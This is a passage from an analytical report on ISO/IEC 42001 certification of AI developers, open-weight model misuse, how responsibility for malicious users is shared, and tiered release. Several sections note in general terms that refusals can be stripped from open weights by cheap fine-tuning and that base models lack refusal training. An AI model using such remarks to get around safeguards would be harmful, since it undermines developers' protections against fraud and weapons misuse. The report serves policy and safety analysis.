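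Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors must also have taken part in earlier management system audits. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough during a transition period that runs into 2027.

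The audit team as a whole must understand risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. This last skill would be useful only after a fraud or an attack has happened.

None of the requirements that NABCB reproduces mentions dangerous capabilities, jailbreaking, red-teaming or malicious fine-tuning. Certification bodies must match their auditors to the client's "technical areas", which they define by the type of AI, such as language processing, or by its application, such as healthcare. A team that knew language processing well could audit a general-purpose model even if none of its members could judge a test of weapons uplift. The certification body can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, and would be wise to do so for a developer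 like Alder.

The audit team must also know ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessments. Its final draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms of the behaviour of "intended users", so some auditors may have learned this narrower meaning.

Impartiality rules bar a certification body from recommending specific solutions, because it would later be auditing its own advice. If Alder's assessment ignored malicious fine-tuning, the auditor could ask why but could not advise Alder to retrain the model as a test.

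Alder might also refuse to show the auditors sensitive records, such as the results of a biology test. The certification body would then have to decide whether it could audit the system adequately without them. If it could not, the audit would have to wait until Alder granted suitable access.

These arrangements can reasonably be defended. Auditors in many fields rely on specialists' records, and an auditor without biology training can still notice that a developer has no record of a test it promised to run. Judging whether the test was demanding enough requires expertise, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no benchmark for it. Manimbo (2026), in *Understanding ISO 42001*, writes that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or "mandate specific technical approaches". Manimbo leads ISO and AI services at Schellman, the auditor of both IBM and Anthropic, so this is also how that firm understands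 the standard.

### The IBM Granite certificate

IBM's Granite is a family of language models for businesses, with weights that anyone can download. In autumn 2025, IBM announced that the management system for these models had received an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Schellman carried out the audit, and that the process took less than three months and produced no nonconformities. Given the durations in Sigman's article, that is not suspiciously short.

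IBM publishes Granite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the models and does not prohibit particular uses. Unlike developers whose licences forbid fraud, IBM therefore cannot rely on its licence to forbid it. Gauthier and Leist put Granite's downloads at more than 30 million.

The announcement describes governance policies, control of training data and transparency. It lists stress-testing against "real-world threats", digital signatures and public benchmarks as work IBM does "beyond certification requirements". This is accurate, because the standard does not require adversarial tests. The certificate is therefore not evidence that IBM's tests were any good.

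The announcement does not mention malicious fine-tuning or weapons, but a marketing article would be unlikely to discuss biological weapons, and IBM has not published its impact assessment. IBM may have studied both subjects in detail. The auditors could have found no nonconformities for that reason, because they accepted a short assessment, or because a gap fell outside their sample.

IBM gave more detail about misuse when it released Granite 4.0 on 2 October 2025. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann) describes a programme that pays outside researchers up to $100,000 for finding flaws, including ways to jailbreak the models. IBM planned to use the results to improve later versions.

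IBM's other measures mainly protect people who want to use the models properly. A digital signature lets a company confirm that its copy of Granite is the one IBM published, but it does not stop a criminal from altering a copy and running it. Granite Guardian, a set of separate models that detect risky prompts and answers, does not stop deliberate misuse either, because a malicious user can leave them out. IBM released base versions of Granite 4.0 alongside those trained to follow instructions. Base models have usually had little or no training in refusing requests, so a malicious user might not need to remove any.

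The models' small size counts in IBM's favour. The largest in the October release had 32 billion parameters and used 9 billion at a time, which is small compared with leading models. IBM could plausibly have concluded that Granite would add little to what a weapons group could obtain elsewhere. Cyberattacks would have deserved a closer look, since IBM's further training of the models included code and cybersecurity material.

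IBM's certificate covers its management system, as the company's earlier announcement correctly stated. But Soule and Bergmann also call the Granite 4.0 models the "first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification". The technology press repeated this claim. For example, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) describes the models as certified. The rules that NABCB reproduces forbid a client from implying that the certification body has certified a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling.

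Schellman finished its audit before IBM released the Granite 4.0 models, so the auditors may have based their conclusions largely on records for earlier models. The certificate gives buyers reason to expect that IBM would put the new models through the same process, and later surveillance visits could check whether it had.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so auditors can examine its records of monitoring and closing accounts. Anthropic (2025) announced its accredited certificate on 13 January 2025, also after an audit by Schellman. It described the certificate as independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks".

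The announcement lists four elements of that framework: policies for ethical and secure development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear responsibilities. Anthropic says testing and monitoring are meant to verify that systems "behave as intended" and to address potential negative impacts. Those impacts could include fraud and weapons, but Anthropic does not mention deliberate misuse.

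Anthropic says the certification builds on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for managing the risks of more capable models. It is unclear from the announcement whether the policy was part of Anthropic's management system, and so whether Schellman had reason to check that the company follows it.

The certificate may cover only Anthropic's commercial services. Anthropic lists it on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of its consumer products to a different page. This suggests such a limit but doesn't prove it. If so, a fraudster with a consumer account might be using a service outside the certificate, even though the model is the same.

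The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows that Anthropic is listed for ISO/IEC 42001 but does not name any products or describe the scope. A certificate must state its scope, and Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center, so customers can check the scope there.

In their public accounts, IBM and Anthropic both present their work on misuse as additional to the certificate, citing IBM's stress tests and Anthropic's scaling policy.

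### Other developers of open models

Alibaba Cloud obtained its certificate on 28 August 2024, about a year before IBM. It develops the Qwen models, which it says have more than 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivative models. People have adapted the models so often that malicious fine-tuning is an obvious subject for their impact assessment. The announcement by the certifier, CQC (2024), does not mention misuse or identify the products in scope, so the certificate might cover the publication of Qwen or only the company's cloud services.

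The Israeli company AI21 Labs also holds a certificate. AI21 Labs' *ISO 42001* describes the certificate as recognition of how the company both creates and uses AI. Plushcap's *ISO 42001*, a summary of that announcement, says the certificate covers the whole product portfolio. Calcalist's *AI21 unveils upgraded long-context Jamba models for enterprises* reported that AI21 has released models from its Jamba family as open models, so a scope that broad should include them.

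A buyer who had heard only that South Korea's LG was certified might wrongly assume that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors had looked at its EXAONE language models. *LG Earns AI Management System Certification, Continues to Drive Responsible Innovation* (LG Electronics, 2024) announces an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for home appliances that use AI. A sister organisation, LG AI Research, develops EXAONE. The certificate it announced in June 2026 was for ISO 27001, the information security standard, according to *LG AI Research Lab earns global information security certification* (Lee, 2026).

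Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'* reported the Samsung division's certificate in June 2023, six months before ISO and IEC published the standard, so the auditors must have worked from a draft. Sigman says a similar claim by another organisation caused lasting confusion, and advises companies to use an accredited certification body.

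Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave a clear scope when it announced its certificate in November 2024, naming four services, including Amazon Bedrock. They did not include Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon has published since. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year after the announcement with no findings. It may have extended the scope, and its *ISO 42001 FAQs* direct customers to the certificate for the current list.

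### Findings an auditor could defend

The clearest nonconformity would be an impact assessment that ignored misuse altogether, because the auditor could cite clause 6.1.4 and point to the document.

Other gaps are easier for Alder to defend:

| What the auditor finds | Could it be a nonconformity? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse in the impact assessment | Yes | Clause 6.1.4 |
| No new assessment before Alder publishes the weights | Yes | Clause 8.4, on significant changes |
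| No record of a jailbreak test that Alder's procedure requires | Yes | Alder's own procedure and clause 8.1 |
| Only accidental misuse | Probably | Clause 6.1.4, on the broad reading |
| Only the original weights, with no altered copies | Arguably | Clause 6.1.4, on a less certain reading |
| Two sentences on misuse, then acceptance of the risk | Only if the reasoning is faulty | Clause 6.1.2 |
| A thorough assessment and a lenient threshold | No | Clause 6.1.1 lets Alder set its criteria |

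The two-sentence assessment is probably the most important of these in practice. Suppose Alder writes that criminals might use its open model for fraud or weapons, rates the likelihood as remote and has an authorised manager accept the risk. Alder has then considered misuse, recorded the result and applied its own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how long or detailed the analysis must be.

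The auditor would do best to ask how Alder reached its rating. If Alder answered that the model refuses dangerous requests, the auditor could point out that anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. The likelihood would then not be realistic, which could support a finding under clause 6.1.2. If Alder cited the laboratory trial in which novices gained no clear benefit from language models, the auditor would have much less to object to, even if a specialist found the answer too optimistic.

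An auditor who still had doubts could record an opportunity for improvement, which Alder would not have to act on. The auditor could also look more closely during the next surveillance visit, but by then the weights would be public.

### What a buyer can infer

If the certificate is accredited and its scope covers the model, a buyer can infer that qualified auditors examined a sample of the developer's work and found a functioning management system. That system should include a process for assessing foreseeable misuse and a manager who accepts the remaining risk. The buyer can also expect the auditors to return each year. The certificate is useful evidence that the developer is organised, and a developer without a process for assessing misuse would have found the audit difficult.

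An organisation may hold a certificate without a long record of good practice. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says a new organisation may be able to get one before it is fully operational, if it can show that its procedures are in place.

A buyer cannot infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the model resists jailbreaking, that anyone tested a maliciously retrained version, or that the developer's limit on weapons risk is strict. The certificate also does not apply to altered copies that other people have uploaded. A company that downloads Granite from an unfamiliar website should check IBM's signature before relying on IBM's certificate.

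Buyers can easily obtain some of the missing information. A certification body must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, with limited exceptions, and Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* refers buyers to a public directory of its clients. The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors relied on, so a buyer can ask the developer for that document and see whether it lists any safeguards against misuse.

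The audit report is harder to get, because the certification body must keep it confidential unless the developer agrees to release it. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask the developer for the part of its impact assessment that covers misuse, its criteria for accepting risk and the results of any retraining tests. A developer that has done this work should be able to provide at least a summary.

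## Who should answer for a malicious user's acts, the developer or those downstream?

A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must allocate responsibilities among everyone involved in its AI system's life cycle, but it cannot bind a stranger who downloads the weights and ignores the licence. ISO and IEC are preparing a guide to the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, which may clarify who should deal with such users. Its early outline assigns this task mainly to companies that provide AI services, which helps little when malicious users run the model on their own computers, without a service provider.

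People disagree partly because "responsible" has two meanings. A developer can have a duty to take precautions against a crime without being to blame when somebody commits it. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with precautions, while courts decide on blame and compensation. Many people who object to holding developers responsible for users' crimes are objecting to the blame, while many who support it mean that developers should take precautions.

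### Allocating responsibilities under A.10

Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate the responsibilities in its AI system's life cycle between itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. Davies shortens this to allocating responsibilities to third parties, which leaves out the organisation itself. Alder, the imaginary developer, could not meet the control by passing every duty to the people who download its model.

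AvISO's *Allocating responsibilities* reproduces the guidance on this control. The guidance recommends that an organisation document all parties involved in the life cycle and their roles, and determine each one's responsibilities. An organisation that supplies an AI system to a third party should also develop it responsibly and be able to provide the necessary documentation.

This works well between companies that know each other. If a bank runs Alder's weights under a contract, Alder can agree to test the model for misuse, and the bank can agree to filter requests, watch its customers' accounts and report incidents. An auditor could read the contract and ask both companies whether they do what it requires.

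Most people who download weights have agreed only to a licence, and Alder doesn't know who they are. Alder could document them as a category, which an auditor would probably accept, since nobody could list millions of downloaders by name. The licence could then assign duties to everyone in that category. Even Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that IBM uses for Granite, makes each user responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate.

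But a formal duty does little to prevent misuse if the person bound by it is the malicious user. CFG gives the example of Meta, whose licence expressly prohibited military uses of its open models but allegedly did not prevent them. Someone who gets an altered copy of a model from a third party may never see the original licence.

The other controls in the group concern suppliers and customers. A certified bank must make sure that what it takes from Alder fits its own approach to responsible AI, so it has a reason to ask how Alder tested the model. The standard's introduction, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also refers to third parties that "provide or develop AI systems for the organization". The customer control requires Alder to consider its customers' needs and expectations, which makes sense for the bank but doesn't help with a fraudster who mainly needs a convincing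 email.

Alder could record who is able to do each task in different situations:

| Task | Alder's hosted service | Weights run by a bank | Weights run privately by a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test retrained versions before release | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| Filter requests and answers | Alder | The bank | Nobody |
| Watch for fraud and close accounts | Alder | The bank | Nobody |
| Remove altered copies from public websites | Not applicable | The website | The website, if the copy is public |
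| Investigate and prosecute crimes | Police and courts | Police and courts | Police and courts |

Control A.10.2 does not specify what to do when nobody can take on a task. If Alder wrote "the user" instead of "nobody", the record would look complete. An auditor should object if Alder's risk treatment depended on that entry, because the plan would rely on malicious users to monitor their own misuse.

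### ISO/IEC TS 25568, a guide to generative AI risks

China's national standards body, SAC, proposed ISO/IEC TS 25568 in 2024. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), an early version of the proposal form, lists Qing An, who had an Alibaba email address, as project leader. The formal proposal went to a vote that October in the subcommittee that prepared ISO/IEC 42001. The proposal was for a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses when a subject is still developing.

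That formal proposal, also titled *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (ISO, 2024), says that ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for the design and operation of AI systems but "does not provide controls related to the risks of generative AI systems". One of the risks listed in the proposal is easier access to knowledge that could help malicious users cause harm without specialist training, such as knowledge about malware or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another criticism is that no standard defines the responsibilities of the different parties.

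This is consistent with Annex A, which has no specific safeguard against fraud or weapons. But a proposal has to justify new work, which gives its proposer a reason to stress the gaps, so the committee as a whole may not share the criticism.

ISO's outline for the guide, dated June 2024 and attached to the proposal, lists objectives for organisations to consider when they identify risks. One is "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge", which the outline marks as new for generative AI. The text beneath it covers easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information, hacking, malware and phishing. ISO/IEC 42001 has no similar objective. A developer that adopted this objective could hardly leave weapons misuse out of its risk assessment.

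The wording beneath the objective is weaker than the heading. It requires that "generated knowledge" fully consider its influence on society's safety and stability, but knowledge cannot consider anything, and the sentence does not identify the organisation that should. Considering an influence is also a much weaker requirement than preventing a catastrophe.

The outline argues that malicious users are difficult to manage at the model level and that platform, service or product providers need to manage them. It concludes that it is "unreasonable to make any single stakeholder accountable for the actions of malicious users", and lists an unreasonable division of accountability as itself a source of risk.

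The conclusion does not quite follow from the argument. If managing malicious users is hard for a model's developer and easier for a service provider, that is a reason to give the service provider most of the work. It does not show that several parties should share it. The outline's table of responsibilities comes closer to the argument than to the conclusion:

| Source of risk | Parties listed in the outline |
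|---|---|
| Objectives that conflict with regulations and ethics | All |
| Training data, algorithms, data annotation and reinforcement learning from human feedback | Data provider, foundation model developer, fine-tuned model developer |
| Testing | AI developer, evaluator and auditor |
| Lack of protection for the model and vulnerabilities in it | AI provider, developer and system integrator |
| Malicious use | AI provider and regulators |

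The outline still gives developers of foundation and fine-tuned models the task of teaching a model to recognise harmful requests, which it includes under data annotation. Developers also take part in testing. But the outline doesn't name the foundation model developer in the row on malicious use, and it presents such use as happening during operation, after the developer's part is largely over.

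This makes sense in the fraud case, where the criminal uses a hosted service. When someone runs the weights privately, there may be no service provider between the developer and the crime. The outline would then leave malicious use to regulators alone, unless publishing weights makes the developer an "AI provider". Alder arguably provides a product when it publishes a model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier AI blurs the roles ISO/IEC 42001 relies on, because some companies are both producers and providers, and fine-tuning makes it harder to distinguish producers from users.

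The table also covers the person who removes a model's refusals, as a "fine-tuned model developer" who nominally shares responsibility for training the model to recognise harmful requests. That category suits a company adapting a model for customer service much better than it suits someone who sets out to remove that training.

The outline's headings for analysing risks, treating them and applying controls have no text under them. Under the proposal, the guide would supply the controls that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, so these empty clauses were to be its most useful part.

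Work on the guide has gone more slowly than its proposers planned. They expected to circulate a committee draft, the first version on which national bodies formally comment, in August 2025 and to publish the guide in January 2027. ISO registered the project in July 2025 but did not open the committee draft ballot until 8 May 2026, almost nine months late. ISO's project page still lists the guide at that stage. Publication in January 2027 now looks unlikely.

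China's market regulator publicised the project on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reports that China has been drafting the guide with several other countries, and calls it the first proposed international standard for governing generative AI. The guide's title matches that of TS 25568, although Xinhua does not give a number. The announcement mentions deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models but not weapons, which may reflect a change of emphasis or just the regulator's choice of examples.

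The committee draft may differ considerably from the 2024 outline. National bodies could have filled in the controls, changed the row on malicious use or removed the sentence about accountability. Until ISO publishes the guide, the outline is good evidence of what its proposers wanted, but not of ISO's settled position.

### Responsibility where control lies

The principle behind the outline's table appears in the proposal for TS 25568, which argues that giving parties duties at stages where they cannot control the risk can be "highly inefficient and resource-intensive". This argument concerns results as well as fairness. Suppose a bank's customer writes a fraudulent email with Alder's model. If the law or a standard made Alder responsible for it, Alder might spend heavily on legal protection without stopping any fraud, while the bank, which could stop it, would have less reason to try.

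The parties also know different things. A Fudan University scholar develops this point in *生成式AI风险治理有了“中国方案”* (2026), a Global Times article welcoming the Chinese-led guide. The model's provider knows how it tested the model and what limitations it found, the application developer knows how the model fits into a product, and the organisation that deploys the product is closest to its actual use. If all three recorded model versions, known limitations and major incidents in similar ways, customers could compare risks, and deployers could tell when to repeat a test or strengthen their protections.

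The article also notes that small companies often rely on other people's models and cannot easily employ their own evaluation teams. They could use the developer's test results and add what they know about their own customers. On this view, the developer remains responsible even when responsibility is shared, because the other parties cannot do their share without its information.

The people behind the proposal have an interest in the outcome. A guide that made service providers responsible for malicious use would benefit Alibaba as the publisher of Qwen's weights. But Alibaba also runs a large cloud service and would carry the provider's duties there. Its interests are therefore mixed, and the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

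Applying the principle requires a clear record of who controls what. Ziosi and colleagues report that organisations have no standard way to list the dependencies in an AI supply chain or the responsibilities where one company's work meets another's. They warn that this creates blind spots where systems are joined and weakens accountability downstream. For example, a company might assume the model's developer had tested for misuse, while the developer assumed the company would add filters.

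A more basic difficulty is that open-weight release changes who has control. Before release, Alder controls every copy of its model, but afterwards it controls only its own. If responsibility depends on control, Alder is responsible for the decision to give control away, and it should have considered, among other things, that it would be unable to stop a criminal afterwards. A developer that cited its lack of control as an excuse would be relying on a situation it had created.

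Defenders of open release can reply that publishers of textbooks and programming tools also give up control. Society does not usually hold those publishers responsible for what their readers or users do. This argument is strong for a model that repeats what a library already contains, but weaker for one that can plan and carry out an attack. Whether it holds therefore depends on evidence about what a particular model adds to what a malicious user could already do.

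### When does a modifier become the provider?

The European Union has an indicative numerical threshold for moving some responsibility downstream. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵ operations. Under recital 109 of the AI Act, the company's duties should be limited to its own changes.

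Suppose Alder trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. A common approximation puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

A modifier would need to use more than 10²⁵ operations to become a provider. At the same number of operations per token, that means further training on about 17 trillion tokens.

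Removing refusals takes far less compute. A few dozen examples can be enough, but even a malicious user who trained the model on 10 million tokens would use only 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 1.7 million times higher. If someone used a billion tokens to teach the model new material on pathogens, the threshold would still be nearly 17,000 times higher than the compute they used.

Cheap malicious fine-tuning would therefore almost never make someone a provider under this rule. Most modifiers who reach the threshold will be well-funded companies, which are also the most likely to comply. Alder would remain the provider of the original model, and its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks would not pass to someone who removed the model's refusals on a rented computer.

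The rule makes more sense as protection for ordinary modifiers. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to assume the duties of the company that trained it. A much lower threshold would burden thousands of such users, and criminals would still not notify the EU's AI Office. A test based on what a change does, such as whether it removes safeguards, would suit misuse better than one based on computing power. But regulators would then have to examine the altered models, and they would find only the public ones.

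### The developer's duty before release

The same facts can support placing the main duty on developers. After release, a criminal will not take precautions, and a small company may be unable to. The developer has the training data, the computing power and the only chance to withhold the weights. *Beyond the binary*, CFG's 2025 report, says developers are the first line of defence and have the primary responsibility for building safeguards into open-weight models. It argues that accountability must go beyond licence terms and include risk assessment to a current, demanding standard before any release.

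Accidents by honest users also support this position. CFG cites research in which people who fine-tuned models for harmless purposes accidentally weakened the safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital could therefore accept its share of responsibility, act in good faith and still produce an unsafe model. An original developer that had studied how easily further training weakened its safeguards could have warned the hospital or chosen more durable ones.

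The duty has practical limits. A developer can retrain its own model, but cannot test every tool that others might connect to the model or every improvement they might make over the next ten years. Strict liability for any resulting crime might also leave open release to the few companies that could bear the risk, and perhaps to those beyond the reach of the courts. A duty to investigate foreseeable changes and act on the results would avoid much of this problem, because a developer could fulfil that duty even if a crime later occurred.

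Other parties can sometimes still prevent harm after the developer has released a model. In the weapons case, a group still needs materials and equipment. CFG recommends closer oversight of laboratory equipment, precursor materials and how people acquire them, as well as better protection of sensitive biological and chemical databases. These measures could stop a group whichever model it used. They would not help against online fraud, which may require little more than a model and a list of addresses.

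CFG does not want developers to bear all the responsibility. It says misuse is too complex for any single organisation to solve, and it gives tasks to governments, research funders and investors. The TS 25568 outline has a similar-sounding sentence about a single stakeholder, but it places responsibility for malicious use with the provider during operation, whereas CFG wants the developer to demonstrate safety before anyone else receives the weights.

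### Release judged by the risk it adds

Developers of open models often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. They reason that if a group can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Moonshot used a similar defence for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

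The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 gives the argument some support. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to determine consequences, and a harm that would have happened anyway is arguably not a consequence of the release. A developer that relied on this would need to show that the attacker had an equivalent alternative and the skill and money to use it.

CFG wants limits on release but also collects evidence for the benefits of openness. A 2021 European Commission study estimated that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with more contributors in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Commission's figure covers open science in general, and CFG acknowledges that there are few studies of open-weight models in particular. The benefits are probably large, but nobody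 can yet weigh them reliably against the expected harm.

The result also depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including what humans can do, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Alder could compare its new model with each of these and publish the most flattering result.

Critics warn that a rising baseline can hide gradual growth in risk. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, and every developer considers 5% negligible. After 20 releases, the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times what it was at the start. Comparing each model with the risk at a fixed date would reveal the increase.

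A related rule in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as a precedent for thinking about added risk. It is stricter than the arguments AI developers tend to make, because a release that added even a little risk would fail it. The comparison is imperfect because a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new open model adds to the earlier ones that people have kept.

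Added risk still matters, especially for a small model that gives attackers nothing new. It would be unreasonable to treat such a model like a leading one. The argument that a release adds little risk is most persuasive when the developer sets the baseline for comparison before seeing the results. It is least persuasive when the new model looks harmless only because of a string of earlier releases.

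### Tiers of release

CFG proposes making each model as open as its demonstrated safety allows, rather than choosing between open and closed. Most models would probably remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. CFG cites UK Biobank and the American genetics database dbGaP, which already control access to sensitive medical data this way. Other researchers could use the model in an isolated sandbox without receiving its weights.

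This would also make control A.10.2 much more useful. A vetted researcher has a name, an employer and an agreement with Alder, so Alder could assign duties on storage, further training and incident reports to someone who had accepted them. It could also end a researcher's access to a sandbox. But if a researcher leaked the weights, Alder would be in the same position as if it had published them, so its own risk would depend partly on how securely every copy was stored.

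Before moving a model to a more open tier, CFG would want credible evidence that the risks could be managed. It points to the safety case, a method used by UK AISI in which a developer makes a precise safety claim and supports it with evidence and reasoning. The burden of proving that release was acceptable would thus fall on the developer rather than its critics.

Experts may disagree about what counts as enough evidence. CFG compares two 2025 reports on biological misuse, one from the American National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. The National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and treated language models as a possible future concern. RAND studied advanced language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both concluded that making a biological weapon still required considerable expertise, but the National Academies'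 report supports continued monitoring, while RAND's supports earlier restrictions. Alder could end up in different tiers depending on which group it asked.

Tiers also work only if most leading developers take part. According to CFG, Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that scored higher on general tests. The comparison shows why one company's restraint may achieve little without a common threshold, although it doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general tests don't measure weapons risk.

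The proposal would disadvantage people outside the leading companies. Access programmes need staff, secure computers and someone to decide who qualifies, and a researcher at a small university may find it harder to obtain credentials than one at a famous laboratory. CFG accepts that some future models might exceed every safe tier and remain unavailable to most of the world. Supporters of open release can fairly object that this would concentrate power in the companies that kept the weights.

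### Evidence that would change the argument

Data on where criminals run open models would help test the principle that responsibility follows control. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a hosting company instead of running their own copy. If most serious misuse went through such companies, there would usually be a service provider between the developer and the crime after all, and the TS 25568 outline would look much more practical. If most of it came from private copies, the case for placing the duty on the developer would be stronger. The incident databases can't settle this because they often don't identify who ran the system.

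The case for a strong developer duty would weaken if tests before release predicted very little about later harm. Researchers could check this by comparing a developer's estimates of what retrained versions of a model could do with what altered copies could actually do a year or two later. Large errors in both directions would be a reason to spend more on other defences, such as checks on laboratory materials. If an attack were traced to a weakness that a routine retraining test would have found, that would be strong evidence for the duty.

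The most useful test of the argument from added risk would give one group a new open model and another group the best older ones, then compare how far each got with a safe version of a dangerous task. Repeating the test for several years, with newer models against the same older ones, would show whether small increases in risk were accumulating. If the difference stayed negligible, that would favour open release, while a steady rise would undermine the claim that each new model adds almost no risk.

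Tiered release depends on restricted weights staying restricted. A record of vetted programmes that produced good research without leaks would answer much of the criticism. If weights leaked frequently, or rivals released equivalent open models within a few months, the developer would have accepted the drawbacks of restriction for only a short delay in open access. That delay might still be useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software, but it would probably help much less against a biological weapon.
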